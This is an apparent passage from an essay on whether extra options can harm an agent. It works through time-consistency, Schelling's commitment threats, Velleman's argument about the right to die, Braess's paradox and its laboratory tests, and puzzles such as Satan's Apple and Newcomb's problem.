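Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed what was wrong with a simple economic argument against making governments follow rules. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that, until then, it seemed that a government with discretion could always do at least as well as one bound by a rule, because it could adopt any policy that a good rule would have required. This argument applies monotonicity to governments. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honoured Kydland and Prescott for this and later work, describes their insight as applying to many decisions about taxes and monetary policy.

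The game between Row and Column can illustrate the monetary case. Row is a central bank, which can keep inflation low (Up) or raise it (Down). Column is the firms and unions that agree on next year's wages, expecting either low inflation (Left) or high inflation (Right). The bank would most like to surprise them, because unexpected inflation would give it a brief boom. The firms and unions know this, so they expect high inflation. The bank's best reply is then to raise inflation, and each side gets 1. If the bank couldn't raise inflation, the firms and unions would expect it to stay low, and each side would get 2.

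Giving up an option can help a government even when it doesn't want to surprise anyone. Kydland and Prescott used the example of building on a flood plain. Suppose a house by the river is worth 3 more to its owner than a house elsewhere, but floods will do damage worth 8 unless the government builds a levee, which costs taxpayers 5 per house. Once the houses are there, a government that wants people to be as well off as possible will build the levee, because it costs less than the damage. People foresee this and build by the river, so owners gain 3 per house and taxpayers lose 5, a net loss of 2. If the government couldn't build levees, anyone who built there would gain 3 and lose 8, so people would build elsewhere and avoid the loss.

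The government's goals stay the same throughout, so its problem isn't self-control. It wants people not to build by the river, but it also wants to protect them if they do. The old argument for discretion would work well enough if the government had only the river to deal with, since its freedom to act doesn't affect whether the river floods. The argument fails because homeowners respond to what they expect the government to do. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* also contrasts this kind of situation with a "game against nature".

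According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a rule can be "no flood relief, period," but it can also specify different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance. The government could agree to protect houses built before a certain date, for example, since that wouldn't encourage anyone to build new ones. A total ban on relief would do needless harm if the river flooded a town that nobody had thought was at risk.

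Governments also find it hard to make rules that they can't undo. A legislature that bans levees can usually repeal the ban, and it will have good reason to do so once people have built houses on the floodplain. If people expect the repeal, the ban won't stop them from building there.

### Is the power to commit just another option?

A defender of freedom can reply that Row gained from having an extra option, the option of giving up Down, rather than from having fewer options. Row gets 2 if it can bind itself and 1 if it can't, so on this view the example supports more freedom.

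Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that an agent that can commit first to any way of randomising over its acts can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. The result depends on the agent being able to commit to randomising. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who had to declare a single move first would always lose, but one who could commit to choosing at random would be no worse off than if both players chose at once.

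Row can also use randomising to do better than 2. Suppose it hands its choice over to a machine that plays Up 40% of the time, and Column knows this. Column expects 0.8 from Left and 0.6 from Right, so it picks Left, and Row gets

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.6.$$

Row is therefore better off when it can choose its own restriction than when it has lost Down. Column gets 0.8, less than it would get if Row couldn't commit.

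But the reply doesn't explain every case. If Row loses Down by accident, it also gets 2, though it never had the power to commit. Row benefits only because Column responds differently when Down is gone, so an outsider who gave Down back to Row would harm it.

The reply also makes it harder to say which of two agents has more freedom. Suppose Row can bind itself, and we add the power to cancel any commitment it makes. Row seems to have gained an option, but Column will now ignore its commitments, and Row is back to 1. The defender can say that Row has lost an option, since it can no longer bind itself for good. That is true, but it means that removing a restriction can take away a freedom. The firm that wanted a loan could make a binding promise only because a court would enforce it. Someone who proposes to free such firms from lawsuits can't appeal to the value of being able to commit, because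 the proposal would take that ability away.

The power to commit can also hurt the agent that has it, because someone else may force the agent to use it. Schelling shows this with a pair of abstract games between North and East. For a concrete example, suppose North and East can carry out a project today that is worth 5 to each of them. Tomorrow, North will decide whether to give East a field, which would leave North 2 worse off and East 3 better off.

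If North can't bind itself, East has no way of getting the field. East could threaten to wreck the project unless North promised to hand the field over, but North would break the promise tomorrow, once the project was finished. So the project goes ahead, and both get 5. If North can sign a binding contract, East can bind itself to wreck the project unless North signs today. North signs, because 5 − 2 = 3 is better than nothing, and East gets 8. North ends up 2 worse off than if it had been unable to commit, even though it chose sensibly at every point.

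Schelling sees the secret ballot as protection against coercion. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, but nobody can force her to vote their way either, because they can't check whether she complied.

The defender might answer that North needs more power to commit. Schelling agrees that North would be safe if, before East made its threat, it could bind itself to keep the field. But East would then have a reason to make its threat sooner. Giving both sides more and earlier ways to commit doesn't determine which of them will gain.

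## How can an option harm someone who never uses it?

North used the power that harmed it when it signed the contract. But an option can also harm someone who never uses it, even when nobody is bargaining. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), the philosopher J. David Velleman describes a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the shop's safe. If he can open it, robbers have a reason to target him, and a hold-up harms him even if the police arrive before he touches the lock.

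Being able to open the safe endangers the cashier even if he makes no mistakes. Robbers would pick him because he would see that he had better open it, so his good judgment is part of what puts him in danger. A man known to be too stubborn to give in would be safer. The cashier is also in danger if the robbers wrongly believe he can open the safe, because they will threaten him with a gun and he will have no way to give them what they want.

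### Dworkin's seven arguments

Velleman takes the point from Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). In *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?*, Stanners (2017) counts seven arguments in Dworkin's essay. Not all of them break the same condition, and one doesn't break any.

| Dworkin's argument | Example | Condition that fails |
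|---|---|---|
| Deciding takes effort | Ten kinds of shirt | No cost |
| The chooser becomes responsible | Prenatal test for Down's syndrome | Independence or no cost |
| Other people expect conformity | A new mixed dormitory | Independence |
| An existing act loses its point | Giving blood once blood is for sale | Independence or stable goals |
| Other people exploit the option | A bank teller who knows the combination | Independence |
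| Only some people have the option | Buying one's way out of conscription | None |
| The chooser may give in to something harmful | Drinking at a party | Stable goals |

The effort of deciding wore Priya out when she viewed thirty flats. The drinker at the party has the same problem as the dieter.

A shortlist does not lighten the burden of responsibility. Before there was a test, parents could not choose whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. A woman who can take the test and end the pregnancy may do what she would have done anyway, but other people can now ask her why. Stith (2011), in a paper published by an academic group that opposes abortion, argues that boyfriends, neighbours and employers may blame women for refusing an abortion. Notes from a class on Dworkin at Pomona College record a student's suggestion that society might also do less for such families, since it could treat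 the child as the parents' choice. In both cases, the independence condition fails. If nobody reacts but she still finds the decision terrible to make, the no-cost condition fails instead.

A new option can create pressure to conform even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose a student values living in a single-sex dormitory at 10. Her college opens a mixed one, which she values at 7, and most of her friends move. They now think her prudish for staying, which lowers the value of staying to 8. She stays, never uses the new option and is 2 worse off. If the college had barred her from the mixed dormitory, she would still have missed her friends, but they couldn't have held her staying against her. Dworkin made a related point in reply to Rawls's remark that nobody has to use a greater liberty. As Green (2012) summarises it in *Dworkin on choice*, everyone else gets the liberty too, so someone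 who will never use it can still object to it.

The blood example is weaker. Richard Titmuss claimed that it becomes harder to give blood altruistically once people can sell it. The philosopher Peter Singer's explanation was that the gift loses its significance when a hospital that is short of blood can buy some. Stanners objects that a gift is altruistic if the donor gives selflessly, whatever else is for sale. That seems right, though a selfless gift can still make less difference than it used to. But a donor whose goal was to keep the hospital supplied loses nothing if it now buys what it needs, so she is worse off only if she wanted the hospital to need her.

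Dworkin objects that letting a few people buy their way out of conscription is unfair, whether or not they use the option. Having the option doesn't make a man with the money less able to achieve his own goals, unless one of them is to share the burden equally. Monotonicity is about the agent's own goals, so it could hold for him even if the scheme is unjust.

### Why a voter is better off without proof

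The secret ballot, which Schelling saw as protection against coercion, works by denying voters the option of proving how they voted. If a polling station gave a receipt to any voter who asked for one, even a voter who never asked could be harmed, because someone could demand the receipt as proof of her vote and punish her for not having it.

Suppose Nora's landlord supports one candidate and she prefers the other. Voting for her candidate is worth 10 to her, and voting for his is worth nothing. If voters can't get receipts showing how they voted, he can threaten to raise the rent of anyone who votes against his candidate, but he will never find out who did. Once receipts are available, he can raise the rent of every tenant who doesn't bring him one showing a vote for his candidate. If the increase would cost Nora the equivalent of 6, she votes for her candidate, never asks for a receipt and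 ends up with 4 instead of 10. If it would cost her 12, she votes for his and ends up with nothing.

So ballot secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could waive it, the landlord would take a refusal as a sign that they had voted against his wishes. A photograph of the marked ballot would show him how someone voted as well as a receipt would.

Secrecy also stops people from selling their votes, which may leave the voter herself worse off. Someone who doesn't care who wins would gladly sell her vote for £20 if a receipt let her prove how she voted. In this case secrecy protects the other voters, whereas it protects the voter herself when someone threatens her.

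### Losing the status quo

Velleman mainly asks whether the law should give patients a right to help in dying. He assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly, but still thinks such a right would harm some of them.

His simplest example is a dinner invitation. Suppose you value an evening at home at 10, going to the dinner at 7, and staying at home after refusing an invitation at 5. You get 10 if nobody invites you, but once you are invited, the best you can do is go, which gives you 7. So you can sensibly accept the invitation and still wish you had never received it. Your host could not have avoided the problem by first asking whether you would like an invitation, since that question is just as awkward to answer.

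People ordinarily treat someone's being alive as a given. Velleman argues that once a patient has a formal option of dying, others will see her staying alive as her decision, and they may expect her to justify it. The seriously ill have the most to lose from this, because company may be much of what makes their lives worth living, and to keep it they need other people to regard them as reasonable. The relatives who judge a patient's reasons may also be the ones paying for her care or exhausted by it. Even if they say nothing, she will guess what they think. She might then be right that dying would be better for her than living under that suspicion, though she would have been best off without the choice.

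Velleman compares this to duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, accepting a challenge could be rational because refusing meant disgrace. But refusing is disgraceful only for someone who could have accepted, so an effective ban removes most people's reason to fight.

The bioethicist Dan Brock replied that patients can already refuse life-saving treatment, which in effect gives some of them the option of dying. Velleman concedes that this may harm them in the way he describes, but says we have to tolerate the harm because people have a right not to have treatment forced on them. He doesn't believe in a comparable moral right to end one's life, and says that if he did, he wouldn't entertain this kind of argument against protecting it. So the argument about options isn't enough to decide the policy, because someone who believes in that right can accept everything Velleman says about the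 burden and still want the law to recognise the right.

Brock's comparison also suggests a way to find out how large the burden is. Patients on dialysis can stop at any time. If their families don't generally expect them to explain why they continue treatment, Velleman may be overestimating the burden.

*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, another reply, describes people requesting euthanasia in an advance directive, signed while they can still think clearly. This helps with Velleman's separate worry that patients are seldom fit to decide by the time dying would be justified. It does less about the problem of having to justify oneself, because everyone who filled in the form would face the question.

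Velleman described himself in an earlier text as "very far from an all-things-considered judgment", and he thinks some people are entitled to help in dying. He would let doctors offer it but never require them to, and he would be most comfortable if nobody wrote the permission down. But an unwritten practice spares patients only while they and their families don't know about it. Once they know, the families can wonder why a patient hasn't asked for help.

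### The best shot in a three-way duel

A skill can have the same effect as an unwelcome option. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson discusses a puzzle from 1946 in which three people take turns shooting at one another's balloons until only one balloon is left. Suppose Alf hits one time in three, Bea two times in three and Cal every time. They shoot in that order, know how accurate the others are, and may miss on purpose.

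Alf should fire his first shot into the ground. If he hit Cal's balloon, Bea would shoot next and would beat him six times in seven. If he hit Bea's, Cal would shoot next and eliminate him. If he leaves them both in, Bea has to shoot at Cal, because otherwise Cal, who can't miss, will shoot at her.

Bea hits with probability 2/3. Alf then has the first shot in a duel with her. He wins it with probability $x$, where $x = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\,x$, because he gets another turn only if both of them miss. That gives $x = 3/7$. If Bea misses, Cal puts her out, and Alf gets one shot at Cal. The chances of surviving are therefore

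$$\text{Alf: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{25}{63}, \qquad \text{Bea: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{24}{63}, \qquad \text{Cal: } \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{14}{63}.$$

Alf's 25/63 is about 40%. Aiming at Cal would have given him about 31%.

Cal is the best shot but has the worst chance of winning, partly because Bea aims at him and Alf lets her, and partly because he shoots last. If he shot before Bea, he would eliminate her and win two-thirds of the time. But the best shot can do worst even without a fixed order. Ferguson also describes a version by the economist Martin Shubik in which chance decides who shoots next. Both of the other players aim at the most accurate one, and with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%, the players win about 30%, 33% and 37% of the time, respectively.

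A more accurate shooter has more options, although accuracy itself is an ability rather than an option. Cal could imitate someone who hits one time in four by sometimes missing on purpose, so he can do everything that person can do and more. If Cal really hit only one time in four and the others knew it, Alf and Bea would shoot at each other, and Cal would fire into the ground until one of them was out. He would then have the first shot at the survivor, with a one-in-two chance of winning against Alf or a one-in-three chance against Bea.

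| Cal's accuracy | What the others believe | Cal's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always hits | The truth | 14/63, or 22% |
| Hits one time in four | The truth | 17/42, or 40% |
| Always hits | That he hits one time in four | 100% |

In the last row, Alf and Bea ignore him until one of them is out. It is then his turn, and he doesn't miss.

### Blaming the reaction

The table seems to support a defence of the claim that more options never hurt. Cal's aim only helps him as long as nobody knows about it. Similarly, the landlord, not the receipt, put up Nora's rent. On this view, other people's reactions cause all the harm.

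This explains most of the cases, and it suggests remedies other than removing the option. Nora could safely have her receipt if a well-enforced law stopped landlords from punishing tenants for their votes. Velleman describes a student whose teacher offers him remedial lessons. The offer implies that he is falling behind, and it may shake his confidence until he does need help. Offering the lessons to the whole class would give him the same option without implying that he is behind.

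But it doesn't restore monotonicity. If adding the option reliably causes the reaction, the agent does worse with it, whoever is to blame. If Cal hit one time in four and someone offered him free shooting lessons that the others would hear about, he should decline the lessons, even if it would be unfair of Bea to aim at him afterwards. The defender can limit the claim to options that nobody reacts to, but that is just the independence condition.

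A subtler defence is that these agents didn't gain an option at all. Velleman himself says the invitation takes away an outcome you could have had before, staying at home without refusing. If so, your new option set doesn't contain your old one, and monotonicity doesn't determine which is better. This defence saves the theorem but makes it much less useful. Very few new options leave the old ones entirely unchanged, so the theorem would no longer cover invitations, ballots or most of the liberties people argue about.

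Some of these harms don't involve a reaction. Velleman points out that we sometimes decline a favour because the other person couldn't have the option of doing it without being obliged to. Suppose a new technique makes it possible for Omar to give his cousin a kidney, and only Omar knows. Nobody will ever blame him for keeping the kidney, but he believes it would be wrong to. He is better off if he most wants to help his cousin. But if he wants to keep both kidneys and do nothing wrong, he no longer can.

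## Can removing a restriction on everyone leave everyone worse off?

Omar was the only person who got his new option, but a new law or road usually gives everyone the same option at once, as happened when the council removed the gate below Ines's ridge. Each person is then affected by how the others use it.

Suppose a town has two shops, and a law makes both close on Sundays. Each earns 2 a week. If only one could open on Sundays, it would take most of the other's trade. If both opened, they would share the same customers as before but pay their staff for an extra day.

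| Who may open on Sunday | First shop earns | Second shop earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first | 3 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the council repeals the law, each shop earns more by opening, whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other stays closed, and 1 instead of 0 if the other opens. So both open, and each earns 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed than if both did. Opening on Sunday, or confessing, is called *defecting*.

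A ban on defecting helps both shops if it applies to both. If it applies to only one, that shop's earnings fall from 1 to 0, because its rival still opens. Row gained when it alone lost an option, because that gave Column a reason to behave differently, but here the rival has no such reason.

A ban that helps both shops may still be bad for the town, since shoppers may like to shop on Sundays. Two firms that would welcome a law against cutting prices are in the same position, and few people would want to help them. The next example has no customers who could benefit from the players' losses.

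### Braess's paradox

Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End every morning. The northern route takes a narrow road to A and then a wide road to End. The southern route takes a wide road to B and then a narrow road to End. A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes $T/100$ minutes if $T$ drivers use it. If one route had more drivers than the other, it would be slower and some of them would switch, so 2,000 take each route and everyone's journey takes

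$$\frac{2{,}000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes}.$$

Now the city builds a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow. Even if all 4,000 take the narrow road to A, they reach B in 40 minutes, while the wide road to B takes 45. So everyone goes by A. For the same reason, everyone at A takes the link and the second narrow road instead of the wide road to End. The journey now takes

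$$\frac{4{,}000}{100} + 0 + \frac{4{,}000}{100} = 80 \text{ minutes}.$$

No driver can gain by switching back, because the northern and southern routes would each take her 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The drivers could all agree to ignore the link, but then any one of them could cut her journey from 65 minutes to 40 by breaking the agreement.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example of this kind in 1968, now called Braess's paradox. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation. In his example, an extra road raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92 when the traffic flow is 6. The road does no harm at a flow of 2, and nobody uses it at a flow of 20.

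Here too, the link's effect depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, it cuts the journey from 55 minutes to 40. It makes the journey longer only if there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. At 6,000, half of them use the link and everyone takes 90 minutes instead of 75, even though this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each driver's best route now depends on what the others do.

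### How much harm can a new road do?

A planner who could assign each driver a route would never lose from a new road, because the planner could leave it empty. With 4,000 drivers, the planner could even shorten the average trip slightly by sending some of them over the link. If 500 drivers took it, they would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. If the drivers took turns, each using the link one day in eight, they would all have slightly shorter trips on average than without it.

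In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) compared drivers who choose their own routes with a planner who assigns routes to minimize total travel time. They assumed that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and that delays are linear, meaning that the time on a road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Under these assumptions, they proved that the drivers' total travel time is at most 4/3 of the planner's.

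The example shows how the proof works. The drivers spend 80 minutes each, or 320,000 minutes in total. The planner could send them out in two halves.

1. The best way to send the first 2,000 is over the link. They take 40 minutes each, or 80,000 in total, which is a quarter of 320,000.
2. Each further driver adds at least 80 minutes to the total. If she takes the link, she spends 40 minutes herself and delays 2,000 others by 0.02 minutes each, which makes another 40. Either of the old routes would add 85.
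3. Adding more traffic never makes the next driver cheaper to send, so the second 2,000 add at least 160,000, which is half of 320,000.

The planner therefore can't get the total below 240,000 minutes, three quarters of what the drivers spend when they choose their own routes. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the same two fractions hold in every network with linear delays.

This also limits the harm that a new road can do:

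$$\text{new total} \;\leq\; \tfrac{4}{3} \times \text{best total with the road} \;\leq\; \tfrac{4}{3} \times \text{old total}.$$

The second step applies monotonicity to the planner. So no new road could have lengthened the 65-minute journey by more than a third, to about 87 minutes. That limit can be reached. If the wide roads took 40 minutes instead of 45, the link would raise everyone's time by exactly a third, from 60 minutes to 80.

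When drivers make different journeys, the limit applies only to their total time, and some drivers' trips can lengthen by far more than a third. Suppose ten villagers have a narrow lane to themselves, and a new junction lets 4,000 commuters use it instead of a wide road. The commuters save about five minutes each, but the villagers' trip goes from six seconds to 40 minutes.

The limit also holds only if delays increase linearly with traffic. Suppose one road takes almost no time until nine tenths of the drivers are on it, then slows so sharply that it takes an hour if they all use it. The only other road always takes an hour. If drivers choose for themselves, nearly everyone takes the first road, until it is no faster than the second. A planner who sent a tenth of them the other way would cut total travel time by about 90%. With delays this steep, Roughgarden and Tardos found no fixed limit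 on the ratio of the drivers' total to the best possible total. They proved only that the drivers' total is never more than the best possible total for twice as much traffic.

### Do people use the harmful link?

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested Braess's paradox in the laboratory. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the first experiment. Six groups of 18 American students chose routes on a network like the one above. A narrow road cost each user 10 points for every person on it, and a wide road cost 210. Theory predicted that without the link, the students would split evenly and pay 300 points each, and that with it, they would all use it and pay 360. Each student received 420 points a round to cover the journey, so adding the link should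 have cut their earnings from 120 points to 60.

Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it. The other three played in the reverse order, and the order made no difference. Without the link, an average of nine students took each route. When the link was available, every student in all six groups was using it by the fortieth round. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that the paradox doesn't weaken as people gain experience.

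Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan and also asked them which network they preferred. In the control groups, 20 of the 36 students wanted to play with the link after 40 rounds without it, but only one did after 40 rounds with it. In the groups where students had both helped to choose the link and paid towards it, six of the 36 still wanted it. All 144 students had earned more without it. Students who used the link in nearly every round and then asked for its removal were being consistent, since using it was the best any of them could do while the others had it.

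Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested 180 students in Arizona on a harder network, with four routes and two free links. After each round, half of the students saw what everyone had done, and the others learned only about their own route.

| Average earnings per round | Without links: predicted | Without links: actual | With links: predicted | With links: actual |
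|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues, control groups | 100 | 95.5 | 40 | 46.5 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, full information | 100 | 91.0 | 50 | 56.6 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, own route only | 100 | 93.5 | 50 | 62.9 |

Students who saw less earned about 11% more when the links were open, because they were slower to discover that the links were worth using. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to free information given to one agent, and here everyone in the group received the information.

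The fall in earnings makes the paradox look larger than it is. In Gisches and Rapoport's network, the predicted cost of the journey rose by 26%, from 190 to 240, which halved what was left of the students' 290 points. Mark, Seale and colleagues found in a later experiment, reported in *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, that a new link raised costs by 37% on average. That is more than a third, but on their network extra travellers could also reduce the cost for others, which Roughgarden and Tardos had assumed could not happen.

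The experimenters chose the delays and made everyone travel in every round. Their results are good evidence that people choose routes as the theory predicts, but they can't show how many real cities have a link like this.

### What happened when cities closed roads

The evidence from real streets is much weaker, and Gisches and Rapoport call it mostly anecdotal. New York closed 42nd Street, a busy crosstown road, for Earth Day in April 1990. People expected chaos, but Alvarez writes in *Want less traffic?* that the New York Times reported in December 1990 that traffic had flowed better. Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, though, so the closure is weak evidence about rush-hour traffic.

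In an older case, Stuttgart improved the roads in its centre in the 1960s without getting the benefits it expected, and traffic is said to have recovered only after the city closed a section of new road. Gisches and Rapoport trace the story to a remark by Knödel that Murchland repeated in 1970.

Planners in Seoul permanently replaced a six-lane highway with a five-mile park, and Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reports that the city's traffic flow improved. This is more informative than a closure on a single Sunday, but it doesn't show that Braess's paradox was the reason. The paradox assumes that the same people make the same journeys by car, and in Seoul some may have taken the bus or stayed at home instead. When a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges became busier, but fewer cars crossed the river in total. To tell the two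 explanations apart, researchers would have to both count and time trips before and after the closure.

Researchers have also looked for harmful links in models of real road networks. Gisches and Rapoport cite a 2008 analysis of 246 road segments in Boston, in which Youn and colleagues concluded that the paradox is more than a curiosity. But this is a prediction that assumes drivers behave as they do in the model, and nobody closed the roads to test it.

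Theorists and observers seem to disagree about how common the paradox is. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that a very large random network with linear delays almost certainly contains routes whose removal would speed up traffic. Tittel says in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* that people rarely witness the paradox in street networks. Both could be right, because real road networks aren't random, and even if harmful links are common, Roughgarden has proved that detecting them is computationally hard.

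### Who would give up the link?

Suppose the city could issue permits for the link, and consider one of the 4,000 drivers.

| Her journey in minutes | Nobody else may use the link | Everyone else may use it |
|---|---|---|
| She may not use it | 65 | 85 |
| She may use it | 40 | 80 |

A driver's own permit saves her 25 minutes if nobody else has one and 5 minutes if everyone does, so she should always accept it. Other people's permits add 20 minutes to her journey if she has no permit and 40 if she has one. When the city opens the link to everyone, her journey goes from 65 minutes to 80, because other people's permits add more time than her own saves. Each driver would refuse to hand back her own permit if the city asked, but they should all agree to close the link.

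Braess's paradox shows that giving everyone an extra option can make them all worse off. This doesn't contradict monotonicity, which applies to a move from one row to the other within a single column, as when the farmer lent Ines a key. Opening the link to everyone changes the column too.

Someone might reply that the link didn't make the drivers freer. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, defines a person's freedom among others as the set of outcomes she can reach, given how everyone else actually behaves. In his example, other people want to ride a shared bicycle only a sixth of the time, but it is missing a third of the time because they keep it in their rooms in case they need it. So the freedom the bicycle gives you depends on their habits as well as on the rules for sharing it. By this definition, a driver has lost some freedom, because she could reach End in 65 minutes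 before the link opened and now needs at least 80.

This is a sensible way to measure freedom, but anyone using it to argue for opening the link would first have to forecast the traffic.

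## Can more options harm a perfectly rational agent?

Each driver on the new link chose the best route available, but her journey still got longer because thousands of other people had the same new option. More options can also harm an agent that chooses alone, even if its goals are stable, having more options uses none of its resources and it never makes a mistake. Such an agent should be able to ignore any option it doesn't want, but it can still do worse if no option is the best or if someone has predicted what it will do with the options.

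### Choices with no best option

Suppose an agent can attempt a task only once and can prepare for as many days as it likes. If it makes the attempt on day $n$, it succeeds with probability $1 - 1/n$. If it never makes the attempt, it fails. Day 100 gives it a 99% chance, but each further day of preparation raises that chance slightly. There is no best day, so the existence condition fails, as it did when Ines could leave at any moment before six.

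An agent may do better with a deadline on day 100, even though the deadline removes infinitely many options that are all better than the ones it leaves. The deadline gives the agent a best option, which is to make the attempt on day 100 with a 99% chance of success. Without a deadline, an agent that waits whenever one more day would improve its chance never makes the attempt.

A rational agent can't always avoid this by predicting its own later choices and doing whatever is best today in light of them. Under that rule, it should wait if it will stop on some later day, and stop today if it won't. Without a deadline, no agent can follow the rule every day. If it stops on day 50, that must be because it would never stop from day 51 onwards, but then the rule would require it to stop on day 51. If it never stops, the rule requires it to stop today. With a deadline on day 100, the agent has to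 stop that day or fail, so it waits on day 99 and, by the same reasoning, on every earlier day.

An agent that can name a day in advance doesn't need the deadline. It can pick day 1,000, for a 99.9% chance of success, even though day 1,001 would be better. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a similar case, in which God lets you live for any finite time you choose. If the value of a longer life approaches a ceiling, they suggest picking a very large number, because that gets you close to the ceiling. If there is no ceiling, they think we can only rank the choices, so asking for two years is better than one, but no answer counts as the rational one.

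Even a finite set of options can lack a best one if the agent's preferences run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. At the top he is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stayed at 0 without the money. A device that stopped at setting 10 would leave him comfortable and $100,000 richer.

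This man is probably not perfectly rational, since no assignment of utilities fits preferences like his. A standard argument against such preferences is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar for each swap to a computer they prefer, and after three swaps will have the original computer and three dollars less.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which the agent's preferences look orderly. Meacham (2010) gives a version with numbers in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on for ever. He offers Eve the first piece, then the second 30 seconds later, then the third 15 seconds after that, and keeps halving the wait so that he offers every piece within a minute. Eve values each piece at its size, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely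 many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which she values at −10.

Eve should apparently take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, the first piece gives her an extra 1/2 and she stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and the first piece still gives her an extra 1/2. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If Satan had offered her only the first ten pieces, she would have taken them all and ended up with about 0.999.

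If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, the argument that she must take every piece is mistaken. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to someone dressing for a party who owns a pair of green trousers that improves any outfit. With finitely many outfits, one must be the best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise adding them would improve it. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so this proof doesn't apply to her. Each piece is worth adding to any selection, but she doesn't have to take every piece, and she would do well to take some large finite number.

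If Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can commit irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no more, she is in much the same position as if she decided all at once. If she can't bind herself but expects to copy her first choice every time, she should refuse the first piece. The case is harder if she can't bind herself and is sure that none of her choices will affect any other. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, although she knows that doing so will leave her worse off. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because when Satan offers her the next piece she is free to change her mind and has good reason to.

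They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. The adviser in charge of piece 37 can't influence the others, so the best that adviser can do for Eve is take the piece. In their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Unlike people with a present bias, who also gain from binding themselves, Eve never changes her values.

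Her commitment would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose she resolves to refuse every piece, but at each offer she has an independent one in ten million chance of giving in. Over infinitely many offers, she will then take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

One reply is that Eve's choices are irrational as a series even if each is rational on its own. Arntzenius and colleagues answer that a rule for judging whole series couldn't guide anyone, because people make decisions one at a time. Meacham thinks that if a theory of choice gives terrible results only for agents that can't bind themselves, those results should still count against the theory. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Eve is open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect, so if nothing can rescue her, being open to one doesn't prove that an agent is irrational.

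The example shows that being able to refuse every offer is not enough to protect an agent, since Eve could refuse any piece. But we can't use it to estimate how often extra options do harm, because nobody will ever receive infinitely many offers in two minutes.

### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent chooses between taking an opaque box alone and taking it together with a clear box that contains $1,000. Before the choice, a predictor who is almost never wrong put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

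| The agent's situation | Opaque box contains | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Can take only the opaque box, and the predictor knows it | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Can take both, and the predictor correctly expects it to | $0 | $1,000 |
| As above, but loses the clear box after the prediction | $0 | $0 |

An agent that would take both boxes therefore loses $999,000 by being free to do so. This doesn't contradict monotonicity, because the independence condition fails. The contents of the opaque box depend on what the predictor expects, which depends on what the agent can do.

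Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the agent can't change that now. If it is there with probability $q$, the opaque box alone is worth $q \times 1{,}000{,}000$ and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

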